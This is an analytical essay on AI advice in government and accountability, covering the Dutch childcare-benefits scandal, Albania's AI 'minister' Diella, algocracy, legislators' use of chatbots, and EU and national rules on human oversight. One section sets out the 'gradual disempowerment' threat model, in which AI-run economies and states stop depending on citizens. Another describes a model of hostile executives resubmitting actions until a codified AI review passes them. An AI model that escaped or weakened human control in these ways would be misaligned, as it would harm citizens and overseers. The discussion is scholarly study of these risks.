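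When the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused parents of fraud, or found a small mistake such as a missing signature, it often demanded that they pay back tens of thousands of euros in childcare benefits. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, partly based on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that they were not told why a score was high. The model caused only part of the harm, because investigators had also treated all the customers of certain childminding agencies as suspects.

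In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote a memo saying the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Her superiors ignored the advice, and parliament didn't learn of the memo until 2020. Until October 2019, the highest administrative court also failed parents by accepting the practice of reclaiming the full benefit. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 blamed almost everyone, including ministers, officials, the courts and parliament itself, which had passed the harsh law.

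The political consequences were much greater than in Australia. Menno Snel, the junior finance minister, resigned in December 2019. In January 2021 Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, resigned as leader of the Labour Party, and Mark Rutte's whole government resigned too. But an election was already due two months later. Rutte's party won it, and he remained prime minister until 2024.

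The state promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for how it had handled data on applicants' nationality, but the fine only moved money from one part of the state to another. In January 2021, prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation, partly because the tax authority shares the state's immunity from prosecution.

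Thompson's account fits both scandals well. In the Netherlands, a whole government resigned without settling which of its members had done what. Australia's royal commission did much better at identifying individuals, but by then many had left government and were hard to penalise.

Elish's idea fits less well. For years the blame fell on the people receiving benefits rather than on the clerks and checkers nearest to the software. The recipients had even less control over the system, and they had to prove that they weren't cheats. They weren't operators in Elish's sense, but blaming them protected the system from criticism in much the same way. The blame might have fallen differently if an official had approved a single dramatic mistake by the software, as in a car crash or an air strike.

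Both schemes also sent people letters, so recipients knew that the state had made a decision about them, and journalists and lawyers had thousands of similar cases to compare. If a model leaves an option out of a minister's briefing, nobody is notified of the omission.

### Whether the public blames politicians less

Politicians would have a reason to use AI for unpopular decisions if it reduced the blame they got. In a laboratory experiment that Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl published in 2022, participants could delegate a task that affected other people's earnings. When the task went badly, those who had delegated it to a machine escaped punishment more easily than those who had delegated it to a person.

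Yochanan Bigman and colleagues reported a similar pattern the same year. In eight studies, people were less outraged by sex discrimination in hiring when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible, even though it had chosen to use the algorithm. They seemed to reason that an algorithm has no prejudice.

Experiments about public officials are more reassuring. When James Igoe Walsh asked Americans in 2015 about military failures involving autonomous weapons, they still held political and military leaders responsible, and also blamed the weapons' designers and programmers. In 2024 Adam Ozer, Philip Waggoner and Ryan Kennedy published two experiments about judges who followed or rejected an algorithm's advice. They found no general shift in blame in either case, and advice from an algorithm made no more difference than advice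 from other sources. But people who thought a judge was abdicating responsibility by agreeing with the algorithm blamed him more.

One possible explanation for the different results is that people more readily excuse someone who hands a task over to a machine than someone who takes a machine's advice and then decides. If so, the flood minister can't expect much sympathy when she blames a chatbot. But the experiments also differ in many other ways. Feier and colleagues used real money and anonymous participants, while Walsh described leaders whose job is to take responsibility. Nobody has compared how people judge the same minister when she makes the same bad decision alone, on AI advice, or by leaving it to AI.

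Participants in all of these experiments were also told that a machine was involved. In real politics, a minister can often choose whether and when to mention it. She has good reason to take the credit for a flood scheme that works and to mention the model only when one fails. Researchers could test whether this helps a minister by having some fictional ministers disclose the AI advice when they announce a decision and others only after it has gone wrong. My guess is that late disclosure would look like an excuse.

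It is sometimes fair to blame a minister less because she followed AI advice. If she used a well-tested flood model, asked what it left out and followed it for good reasons, she may deserve less blame for a bad result than a minister who trusted her instincts. The danger is that voters will be just as lenient with a minister who followed the model without questioning it.

### Albania's AI minister

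In September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his new cabinet. He said it would take charge of public procurement, the government's buying of goods and services, and make tenders completely free of corruption. Diella appears on screen as a woman in traditional Albanian dress. AlgorithmWatch notes that an actress has sued over the use of her likeness.

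Diella is legally a project of Albania's prime minister, Rama, rather than a minister, and he answers for it. Albania's constitution allows anyone who can stand for parliament to become a minister, and only adult citizens can stand. The president's decree avoided this problem by making Rama responsible for the creation and operation of a virtual AI minister.

Diella's work has also been more modest than its title. It began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, where it helped people find and obtain official documents. The state's IT agency developed it with Microsoft. When Rama announced its promotion, the government didn't explain how people would supervise it or prevent someone from manipulating it. He described the move into procurement as gradual, and the announcement didn't list any contracts that Diella had awarded.

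None of Bovens's stages can apply to Diella itself. It addressed parliament by video that September, but it couldn't reliably explain why it had preferred one bidder. Parliament can condemn it, but it has no salary or career to lose. A company that loses a tender unfairly needs a person or an office to complain about.

People write the criteria for a tender, decide what Diella may read and maintain the software. In December 2025 an Albanian court placed the director and deputy director of the agency that built Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated suspected tender-rigging. The two are only suspects, and the case doesn't show that anyone tampered with Diella. But a system meant to take people out of procurement still depends on the honesty of the people who run it, and calling it a minister draws attention away from them.

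Rama's idea has some merit. Procurement corruption often depends on an official quietly favouring a friend, and software that applies published criteria to every bid would make that harder. But Albania could get this benefit without an AI minister if the software scored the bids, a named official signed the award, and the scores and any departures from them were open to inspection.

### The case that AI makes government easier to examine

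Private conversations between ministers and advisers usually leave no transcript, so an inquiry has to rely on memories and notes. Even written messages disappear. Rishi Sunak told the British Covid inquiry in 2023 that he no longer had his WhatsApp messages from the pandemic because he had changed phones several times. A chatbot can save the full text of a minister's question and the answer, with the time. On this view, the record of Kyle's seven prompts is a small improvement on the past, because we know more about them than about most of what his human advisers told him.

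An auditor can also repeat an exchange with a chatbot if the ministry has kept the prompt, the documents and the exact version of the model. Suppose she runs the flood minister's saved prompt 200 times, and four of the answers include the option of moving coastal residents. She then deletes the words "within this year's budget" and runs it another 200 times, and 120 of the answers include the option. This is good evidence that the phrase kept the option off the list, and she can ask who wrote it. She couldn't rerun a conversation with a human adviser. The test can't show what the minister would have chosen after seeing the option, but that is equally hard to establish when a human adviser leaves an option out.

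Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that American government agencies need expertise to regulate complicated things, but the more expert they become, the harder it is for courts, Congress and the public to follow what they do. Lawmakers and judges have responded by demanding more records and procedures, which have themselves become hard to follow. Caputo's example is a recent change to one number, the limit on fine particles in the air. It took three years, and the agency processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation.

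A person reading one comment a minute would need about seven years of full-time work to read all the comments. Caputo thinks AI could let overseers search such a record with little effort, translate the technical parts and find the assumptions on which a conclusion depends. They could then test whether an agency's reasoning was sound, whereas today they often check only that it followed the procedure. He also proposes a dossier on each AI system an agency uses, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, so that overseers can examine the system too.

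AI search could have helped in both of the benefits scandals. The legal warnings about Robodebt and Palmen's memo were in the files for years. A committee with access to those files and a good search tool might have found the warnings or the memo in an afternoon. But the committee didn't have the files, and AI can't search documents that a government won't hand over. The Dutch government changed its practice after the scandal, and since 2021 ministers have sent parliament the internal notes behind many of their decisions. This suggests Germany's government could also disclose more of its "interim results" if it wanted to.

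Caputo separates understanding why an agency made a decision from knowing who is responsible for it. AI seems much more useful for the first. A committee could use a model to find that the case for city walls depends on a cost estimate on page 180, but if five officials and two models handled that estimate, the committee would need a record of who changed it and when. The committee's model may also have the same blind spots as the ministry's and so miss the same errors.

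His argument works best for formal decisions by agencies, which already have to keep a record and give reasons. American agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", so outsiders at least know which uses to ask about. But they can learn little from an inventory about what a minister asked a chatbot. And once ministers know that parliament or a newspaper may read their prompts, some will stop asking embarrassing but useful questions, such as what "quantum" means. Others will ask them on a private account, and the German ministry's distinction between official and private use would then keep parliament and newspapers from seeing the answers.

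## Whether AI advice strengthens or weakens self-government

Records of a minister's prompts would help parliament question her about AI advice, but they wouldn't settle whether she should rely on it at all. Some critics think citizens lose control of a government if they can't follow its reasoning, or if it no longer needs them. Other people think AI could give backbench legislators and voters expert help that now mostly only ministers and large companies can afford.

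### Decisions that citizens cannot follow

The philosopher John Danaher's 2016 paper *The Threat of Algocracy* uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part. An algocracy can arise without a machine seizing power. Danaher compares it to an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to whatever shelf has space, so unrelated products sit side by side. The workers know why the company does this, but they can't find anything without the software.

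His argument is short:

1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves people less room to do either.
3. This reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Legitimacy here means a government's right to impose its decisions on people. Danaher thinks it depends on both results and procedure. If software picked better flood schemes than officials do, that would count in its favour, but a town denied a flood wall would still lack reasons it could examine. He doesn't expect citizens to understand every detail, but he thinks they should be able to challenge the factors a system uses to find likely tax evaders, not just be told that it finds them. Trade secrets, machine learning and layers of software written by different teams make that difficult.

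One objection is that citizens couldn't follow expert government before AI either, since few voters can check, for example, a hydrologist's flood model. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* reviews evidence that human decisions are often opaque too, and argues that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. Danaher replies that deference to experts is a compromise we should escape if we can, and that data-mining may widen the gap between experts and everyone else. This reply shows that expert government has a fault, but not that AI makes it much worse.

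The flood case suggests that Danaher's premise about understanding is more convincing when a model's output decides the outcome than when officials turn its advice into a public rule. The National Farmers' Union could criticise the old British funding method because its rules were known. If a language model had ranked the schemes directly, the union might have needed hundreds of test runs to find a bias against rural areas. If a model had only helped officials write the rules, the union could have criticised them as easily as the old ones.

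Chatbots also differ from the data-mining systems he had in mind, which often produced a score without an explanation. A chatbot gives reasons in plain language. Citizens can judge whether those reasons are good, even if the reasons had little to do with how the model produced its advice. But citizens can't tell from the reasons which options the chatbot left out.

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that powerful people must offer explanations that reasonable citizens can understand, and treats legitimacy as a matter of degree. On this view, a government that relied on AI advice might become somewhat less legitimate without losing its right to govern.

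In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that publishing technical details mostly empowers AI experts. She wants governments to justify a whole system, including who gains and who loses from it, by standards the public can dispute. One of her cases is a March 2025 policy under which the US State Department used AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. News reports counted 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half, and the government didn't explain how it used the AI. The public could not have judged whether the policy was fair from a list of the phrases the software looked for. A flood ministry could meet Pamuk's standard by publishing its aims and the kinds of places that lose out, even if nobody could fully explain why one village ranked below another.

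### Governments that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry less about whether citizens understand their government than about whether it will still depend on them. People influence governments deliberately, by voting and protesting. They also do so without trying, because governments need their taxes, their work and their cooperation. Applied to governments, the argument goes like this:

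1. Governments serve people partly because they need them.
2. AI takes over much of the work, because countries and companies that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't.
3. Governments then have less to lose by ignoring their citizens.
4. Those who profit from AI use their money to influence policy and culture, which speeds up the change and makes it harder to resist.
5. Elections continue, but votes have little effect on what governments do, and people can't regain their influence.

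Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence over government without any AI rebelling. They expect politicians to ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is, and they think this advice would contribute to the loss. Crime might fall and public services improve at the same time. The loss of influence could still become permanent, they think, and might even end in human extinction.

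Their evidence that governments serve people because they need them includes "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. Political scientists disagree about how strong this effect is. Michael Ross argued in 2012 that oil wealth helps autocrats stay in power. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over many decades, found in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. The comparison is therefore more worrying for countries with weak institutions than for established democracies.

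Pensioners are another difficulty for the argument. They do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners' votes matter only because officials, judges and soldiers respect election results. If so, the influence of those votes depends largely on whether governments still need people to enforce their orders.

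The most persuasive part of the argument is that AI could replace many of the people a government needs to suppress dissent. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and the security forces held back, which autonomous weapons might not do. Surveillance also used to need many people. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, notes that the East German secret police had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for a population of 16 million, about one for every 60 people. AI could watch everyone for a fraction of the cost. Page also cites a study of Chinese government purchases, which found that local unrest increased demand for facial recognition. The study is evidence of what an autocracy wants, but it doesn't show what a democracy would do with the same tools.

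The economic step is still a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of the American economy has stayed near 60% for over a century, despite repeated waves of automation. They expect AI to be different because it could replace people in nearly all mental work, not just in particular tasks. AI has become much more capable since they wrote, which makes this more plausible, but no government yet gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits.

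AI that only gives advice would cause little of this. A minister who asks a chatbot about flood walls still needs taxpayers to fund them and engineers to build them. The danger grows if she then dismisses the officials who might have objected.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and treat citizens almost as onlookers. People have organised against disruptive technology before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded protection from AI during their 2023 strike. Jedlička thinks workers displaced by AI may organise better than earlier ones because many are highly skilled. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's stronger protection for workers, for example, may reduce the disruption there.

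Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and resist, and they answer that losing influence in one area, such as the economy, makes it harder to resist in others, such as politics. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so resistance would have to come early. Jedlička's point about different countries is harder to answer, because Kulveit and colleagues predict a "global and permanent" loss. They could reply that military competition would push every country the same way, but that is an additional prediction, and countries have often responded differently to the same pressure.

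### Procedures that a later government inherits

Governments that worry about AI usually respond with fixed criteria, standard checks and records. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) uses a formal model to argue that such procedures can help a later leader who wants to abuse them.

The model has two main players, the institutions that adopt AI and the executive that later inherits it, and it runs in three stages. First, lawmakers set safeguards, such as limits on who can submit proposals for review and ways to reverse bad decisions quickly. Next, institutions acting in good faith, but under pressure to save money, choose how many decisions to put through AI-assisted review and how far to standardise that review (Peterson calls this codification). Finally, a new executive takes over, which may be democratic or may want to escape the checks on its power.

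Some executive actions are clearly legal, some are clearly illegal, and others are open to dispute. The review either passes an action or flags it. Peterson calls the boundary between passed and flagged actions the "alignment surface". A hostile executive can break the rules openly, or it can revise a disputed action until the review passes it. Suppose each version has a 1% chance of passing, weakening a check on power and lasting long enough to matter. The executive would have an 18% chance of success with 20 versions and a 63% chance with 100. In an ordinary ministry, the executive would have to persuade many officials, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist.

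In the simplest version of the model, the chance that this quiet kind of abuse succeeds is

1 − e^−(μ + ηxs)

where x is the share of decisions that go through the review, s is codification on a scale from 0 to 1, μ is the vulnerability that exists without the system, and η measures how easily insiders can exploit it. Better safeguards lower μ and η. Codification also makes open abuse easier to catch, so it has two opposite effects.

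The table uses invented numbers to show both for a country where 40% of decisions go through the review, η is 1, μ is 0, and a hostile executive has already taken office.

| Codification | Open abuse succeeds | Quiet abuse succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 18% | 28% |
| 1 | 0% | 33% | 33% |

This reversal is Peterson's main result. Early codification protects the country because it exposes blatant violations. Once it has exposed most of them, more codification mainly helps insiders learn what will pass. The effect also depends on how many decisions go through the review. If only 10% did, moving from half to full codification would still cut the total risk, from 17% to about 10%.

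Governments may pass the safe point without noticing. As they put more decisions through the review, they run short of people to examine doubtful cases, so they standardise further. Later democratic governments may undo only part of this because rebuilding the system is expensive.

Clearer rules might also leave fewer disputed actions to exploit. Peterson accepts that the reversal would disappear if the range of disputed actions shrank fast enough, but he replies that some disputes are about values, which no rule can settle in advance. That is plausible, but how fast the range shrinks is an empirical question, and his model contains no data. The reversal also follows fairly directly from his assumptions that codification does less and less to deter open abuse but keeps helping insiders.

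Peterson separates two parts of codification in his model. Records that help auditors always reduce the risk, and only stable criteria that insiders can test their plans against increase it, so the model is not a case against keeping records. He also expects the problem to be weaker where AI only advises. A minister's chatbot poses less of this risk than software that checks every flood grant against the rules, because a successor could use that software to find a lawful-looking way to send the money to loyal districts.

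Hostile successors are a realistic possibility. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, cite data showing that 45 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2024, while only 19 were becoming more democratic.

### Cheap expertise for legislators and voters

AI could improve government because politicians and voters often make decisions with poor information. If expert advice corrects their mistakes, and AI makes such advice cheap, more of them can judge policies without relying on lobbyists or party leaders.

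*The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025) supports the claim that expert advice helps. It tested what American legislators and a large sample of the public knew about how policy proposals would affect public finances. The legislators' beliefs were inaccurate and biased, but they became more accurate and more closely related to the legislators' positions on the proposals after the legislators received expert research. The legislators were no better than the public at learning from the research or using it to judge the proposals.

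Voters learn roughly as much from chatbots as from search engines, and the same should be true of legislators if they learn much as other people do. A legislator with capable staff might therefore save time by using AI without becoming much better informed. One with no staff, who would otherwise not have looked anything up, could learn a lot from it.

Advice from AI may not work as well as the research provided in the legislators' study. The researchers chose what to provide, whether or not it suited the legislator, whereas a legislator using a chatbot chooses the question and can stop when she likes the answer. She might also believe a wrong estimate as readily as a correct one. Researchers could test this by randomly giving legislators a budget office's estimate, an AI estimate with its sources, or an AI estimate containing a deliberate error. They would measure how accurate each group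 became and how many legislators noticed the error, then tell everyone the correct figure.

The study's other main finding is that legislators did seem to rely on accurate beliefs by the time they voted on bills, which it attributes to legislative institutions and processes. If so, a party leader who used AI to write a bill overnight and skip the hearings could leave members worse informed, even if every chatbot the members consulted was accurate.

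Schneier and Sanders would rather have a legislator draft bills with a trustworthy AI tool under her own control than with lobbyists. But they call AI a "power-enhancing technology" and warn that legislators could also give away their own power by using it to write the wishes of party leaders or interest groups into law. In an early case from 2023, Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT write a proposal to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously before he revealed that ChatGPT had written it. He got a usable law without a lobbyist, but his colleagues didn't know to check it for a chatbot's mistakes.

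Lobbyists have AI too, but equal access could still narrow their advantage over legislators. Suppose a legislator's office can study 20 bills a year closely and a large lobbying firm can study 200. If AI triples both numbers but only 300 bills matter, the office can study 60 and the firm can study all 300, so the firm goes from studying ten times as many bills as the office to five times as many. The firm could then use its spare capacity to write more amendments, which the legislator would also have to read.

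Page makes a similar case for voters, who could use AI to check politicians' claims and compare them with past statements. In 2016 Brazilian activists launched a project whose software, Rosie, flags suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes the results. Page's optimistic scenario requires that AI models serve each user's interests and that their developers have little central influence over political content. Recent disputes over Grok's instructions and the American rules on "woke" AI make those conditions hard to take for granted.

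Danaher doubted that personal AI assistants would solve the problem he described, because most people would depend on whoever built the assistant. He also noted that in the best chess teams of people and computers at the time, the people tended to defer to the computer, so a voter might get better answers while understanding less. But chess players agree on the goal, and voters may not. A voter can defer to an assistant about what a flood wall costs and still decide for herself whether protecting farmland is worth it.

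People might lose something by letting even a perfectly reliable assistant take part in politics for them. Lazar and Cuéllar argue that taking part in government is valuable in itself, partly because people learn from it and can stop intermediaries from diluting what they want. They also value delegation, because governments need expertise and not everyone wants to spend their free time on politics. By this standard, a chatbot that helps a resident argue with the council is better for self-government than one that speaks for her without asking.

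### What each argument predicts

These arguments are compatible, since AI could help legislators in 2027 and a would-be autocrat in 2029. But they lead us to expect different things over the next few years.

| Argument | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Danaher on understanding | Outsiders find AI-assisted decisions harder to explain and challenge | Outsiders follow them as well as comparable decisions made without AI |
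| Kulveit and colleagues on dependence | Governments respond less to citizens where AI replaces more workers, officials and soldiers | Governments stay responsive where AI has replaced the most people |
| Peterson on turnover | After a change of leader, more disputed actions pass official review where AI review is widespread and standardised | Such actions are no more common there than elsewhere |
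| Schneier and Sanders, and Page, on cheap expertise | Legislators with few staff hold more accurate beliefs and copy less text from lobbyists | Their beliefs don't improve, or lobbyists and party leaders gain more |

Some evidence will be easy to misread. If courts overturn fewer of a ministry's decisions after it adopts AI review, the decisions may be better, or a new minister may have learned how to make bad ones look lawful. Researchers could ask independent experts to judge a sample of decisions on their merits, without telling them which ones used AI or passed review. If the approved decisions were also better on their merits, that would be evidence of improvement. If they were better documented but no fairer, Peterson's explanation would become more likely. Similarly, a fall in protests could mean that people are satisfied or afraid, and anonymous surveys would help show which.

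Worldwide counts of democracies are a poor test of how AI advice affects self-government. Lazar and Cuéllar report that the number of people living in democracies fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.3 billion in 2024, but most of that fall came before chatbots were common, and much of it reflects a single decision to reclassify India. They also recall early predictions that AI-generated content would bring down democracies, and judge that such content had proved more or less irrelevant by September 2025. Comparing agencies within one country would be more informative, because they share the same leader, courts and press.

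Researchers could do this in the United States when a new president takes office in January 2029, starting from federal agencies' inventories of AI uses. They would also need to find out how standardised each agency's review is, and whether political appointees can resubmit a rejected action as often as they like. If the new president respected the limits on presidential power, the comparison would reveal little about Peterson's model, which concerns leaders who don't.

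The argument that cheap expertise helps legislatures is easier to test, because a legislature could give AI tools to a random half of its members' offices and compare what members know a year later. Citizens' gradual loss of influence will probably be the hardest to detect early, since Kulveit and colleagues expect its first stages to look like prosperity. One early sign would be a government that collects a growing share of its revenue from AI companies and becomes slower to change policies that most voters oppose. No experiment can settle Danaher's premise that citizens must be able to understand a decision for it to be legitimate, and someone who judges decisions only by their results, such as whether a flood wall holds, will reject that premise.

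## Rules and working practices meant to keep decisions accountable

Even people who judge a government only by its results need records to find out why a flood wall failed. Governments have written many rules on AI in the past few years. Most cover software that makes decisions about individuals or is used to influence voters, and few cover a minister who asks a chatbot for advice.

### The European Union's AI Act

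The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as "high-risk", including those intended to influence an election or how people vote. The Act covers them to protect the right to vote from outside interference and to prevent harm to democracy, according to the European Commission's *Recital 62*.

An AI system belongs in this high-risk category only if its purpose is to influence votes and people see its output directly, according to *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), in which EPD, a European network of democracy organisations, analyses draft guidelines. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies as high-risk, for example, a campaign chatbot that argues for a candidate and an app that matches voters with parties, but not software that schedules rallies or drafts slogans for party staff to review.

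Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a general chatbot does not count as a voting-advice tool if it has sufficient safeguards, such as declining to give voting advice. A chatbot without them could count as one, though EPD complains that the draft leaves the scope of this rule unclear. The models that recommended parties to Japanese voters would be a good test case if they did the same in Europe. The Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026.

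None of the Commission's examples concerns advice to ministers, but another high-risk category covers AI that helps judges interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. A system that drafts a court order to pay a small, undisputed debt is therefore high-risk, even though one that drafts options for spending £600 million on flood defences is not.

Rangone and Megale (2025), in *Risks Without Rights?*, argue that the omission covers some of the most sensitive uses of AI in government, including drafting laws, finding rules to repeal and sorting consultation responses. They want these uses to have human oversight by experts from different fields, transparency and public training data. They think a public register would be enough for tools that summarise bills, which they consider unlikely to affect anyone's rights directly. That seems too lenient, since AI summaries can leave out minority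 opinions and members of parliament may read nothing else.

The Commission can't easily fill the gap. It can add new uses to the high-risk list only within areas the list already covers, and Rangone and Megale doubt that lawmaking fits any of them. Adding a new area would require new legislation.

There is a reasonable case for leaving ministers out. Voters can remove a minister, unlike a judge, and parliament can reject her plans. Many governments would also object to an EU law on how their ministers take advice. But these are better arguments against requiring a risk assessment for every ministerial chatbot than against requiring ministries to keep records.

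Article 14 of the act, on human oversight, applies only to high-risk systems, so it doesn't cover the minister's chatbot either. It requires developers to enable overseers to understand a system's limits, notice when it goes wrong and "remain aware" of automation bias, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on developers doesn't adequately address other causes of the bias, such as the conditions in which people use the system, and that a duty to make people aware is hard to enforce.

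A separate labelling duty covers AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest. It doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. A ministry that had AI write a speech, as Wildberger's apparently did, could probably avoid the label by having an official read the speech first.

The duty that clearly applies to a ministry's everyday chatbots is staff training. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty in July. Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff knew enough about AI. Now they must "take measures to support" staff in learning about it, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A ministry can probably comply by offering a short course, even if its minister doesn't attend. AlgorithmWatch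 had feared that the change would remove the duty from organisations altogether.

The Omnibus also delayed the high-risk rules for elections and courts from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply. The AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for defence or national security, so it doesn't protect against a bad summary in an intelligence assessment.

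### The Council of Europe's convention and national guidance

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has drawn up a convention on AI that could reach further. It requires governments to prevent AI from undermining democratic institutions, and it covers public authorities' own use of AI. But it lets each country decide how to meet these requirements, so a government could sign it without changing how its ministers use chatbots.

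The convention also isn't in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including Britain and the United States, but only the EU had ratified. It did so on 15 May, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Because the EU is not a member state, the convention still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them by member states.

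An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office, M-25-21, directs US federal agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI and have people oversee it. AI is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A chatbot that suggests options to a cabinet secretary would rarely qualify, and the memo excludes national security systems. By Caputo's figures, agencies put only about one in eight of their reported AI uses in this category. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that an order of 29 September 2026 told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so searches for later guidance may need the new term.

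Britain's AI Playbook applies to officials who use chatbots for policy work. It calls for "meaningful human control at the right stages" and tells officials to check AI output. But it is guidance, not law, and AlgorithmWatch points out that it assumes the person checking can tell what the AI contributed. Britain also publishes transparency records on the algorithmic tools its departments use, including Redbox and a Treasury system for searching documents. The records describe each tool but not what anyone asked it. Britain had published only 33 by January 2025, and parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised the slow progress.

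The German federal guidelines call for human oversight and traceable results, and recommend trying several prompts. They let each authority decide where it can use AI without losing traceability. Switzerland's centre for AI expertise comes closest to Bovens's idea of accountability, because it tells officials that they must be able to justify any decision based on a generative AI tool's results. AlgorithmWatch wants to know how officials would do this. To justify a list of options, an official would need to know what else could have been on it.

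### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

Nearly all of these rules rely on a person to catch the AI's mistakes. In 2022 Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, examined 41 policies that required human oversight. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make matters worse by making faulty systems look safe. He wants agencies to show that oversight works for a particular system before they use it, and to submit their evidence for public review.

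Later experiments mostly support him. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to about 20% and 45%. Expertise helped, but wrong suggestions still often misled specialists who were looking directly at the evidence.

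Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission tested human oversight of biased AI advice by having 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions. They reported that participants followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one, so the human check didn't prevent the discrimination.

A 2024 review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. They tended to gain from working together when the person was better than the AI at the task, and when the task was to create something rather than choose between options. This suggests that AI may be more useful for drafting flood options than for choosing among them, though few of the experiments resembled policy work.

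Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". Removing the human would hardly help a minister, however, because somebody has to make the decision. Green's demand for evidence is easier to apply. Airports test security staff by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. A ministry could similarly remove an option or change a figure in some AI drafts, count how many reviewers notice, and correct the drafts before anyone uses them. If reviewers caught 70% of the wrong figures but only 5% of the missing options, the ministry would know it needed another way to find omissions.

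### Seven working practices

Debora Pfaff, who described AI as a co-author of analysts' reasoning, makes five recommendations to intelligence agencies:

1. Separate AI's contributions from the analyst's and describe the prompts.
2. Require dissent, devil's advocacy and other methods that keep human thinking central.
3. Use several models together with human judgement.
4. Train analysts to recognise AI's weaknesses.
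5. Keep logs and hold reviews that show when AI-derived judgements led to mistakes.

AlgorithmWatch proposes three principles for officials, which it calls tentative. Officials should treat every AI output as a first draft that reflects choices they didn't make. They should show how they challenged or accepted those choices. Their organisation should have staff record and discuss what they learn. Neither Pfaff nor AlgorithmWatch has tested these ideas, so the evidence for them has to come from elsewhere.

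**Recording prompts.** Software can automatically save each question and answer, along with everything an auditor needs to rerun the exchange. Storage costs almost nothing, but sorting the records later can take a lot of staff time. If 12 officials each have 20 exchanges a day for 60 days, reading all 14,400 at one a minute would take 240 hours. If officials instead tag each exchange they use in a paper, and they use one in ten, tagging takes about four hours in total at ten seconds each. Separate official accounts would also avoid the sorting problem that arose over Kyle's prompts.

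AlgorithmWatch asks whether documentation changes behaviour or just creates paperwork. In an experiment that Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, participants made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when they were accountable for other things, such as speed. Documentation may therefore do little good unless officials expect to be asked whether the advice was right.

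**Marking AI contributions.** Readers who know where AI was used can look for the mistakes that models tend to make, but marking the text probably won't make it less persuasive. In a 2025 experiment, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written policy messages, and labelling the messages as AI-generated made no significant difference to how much they changed opinions. A general label also becomes uninformative if officials use AI on every document. A specific note beside a cost estimate would be more useful, such as "model extracted this from the 2024 inspection report; J. Patel checked it against page 12". That takes a few minutes per figure, so a ministry might do it only for the figures and claims on which the decision depends.

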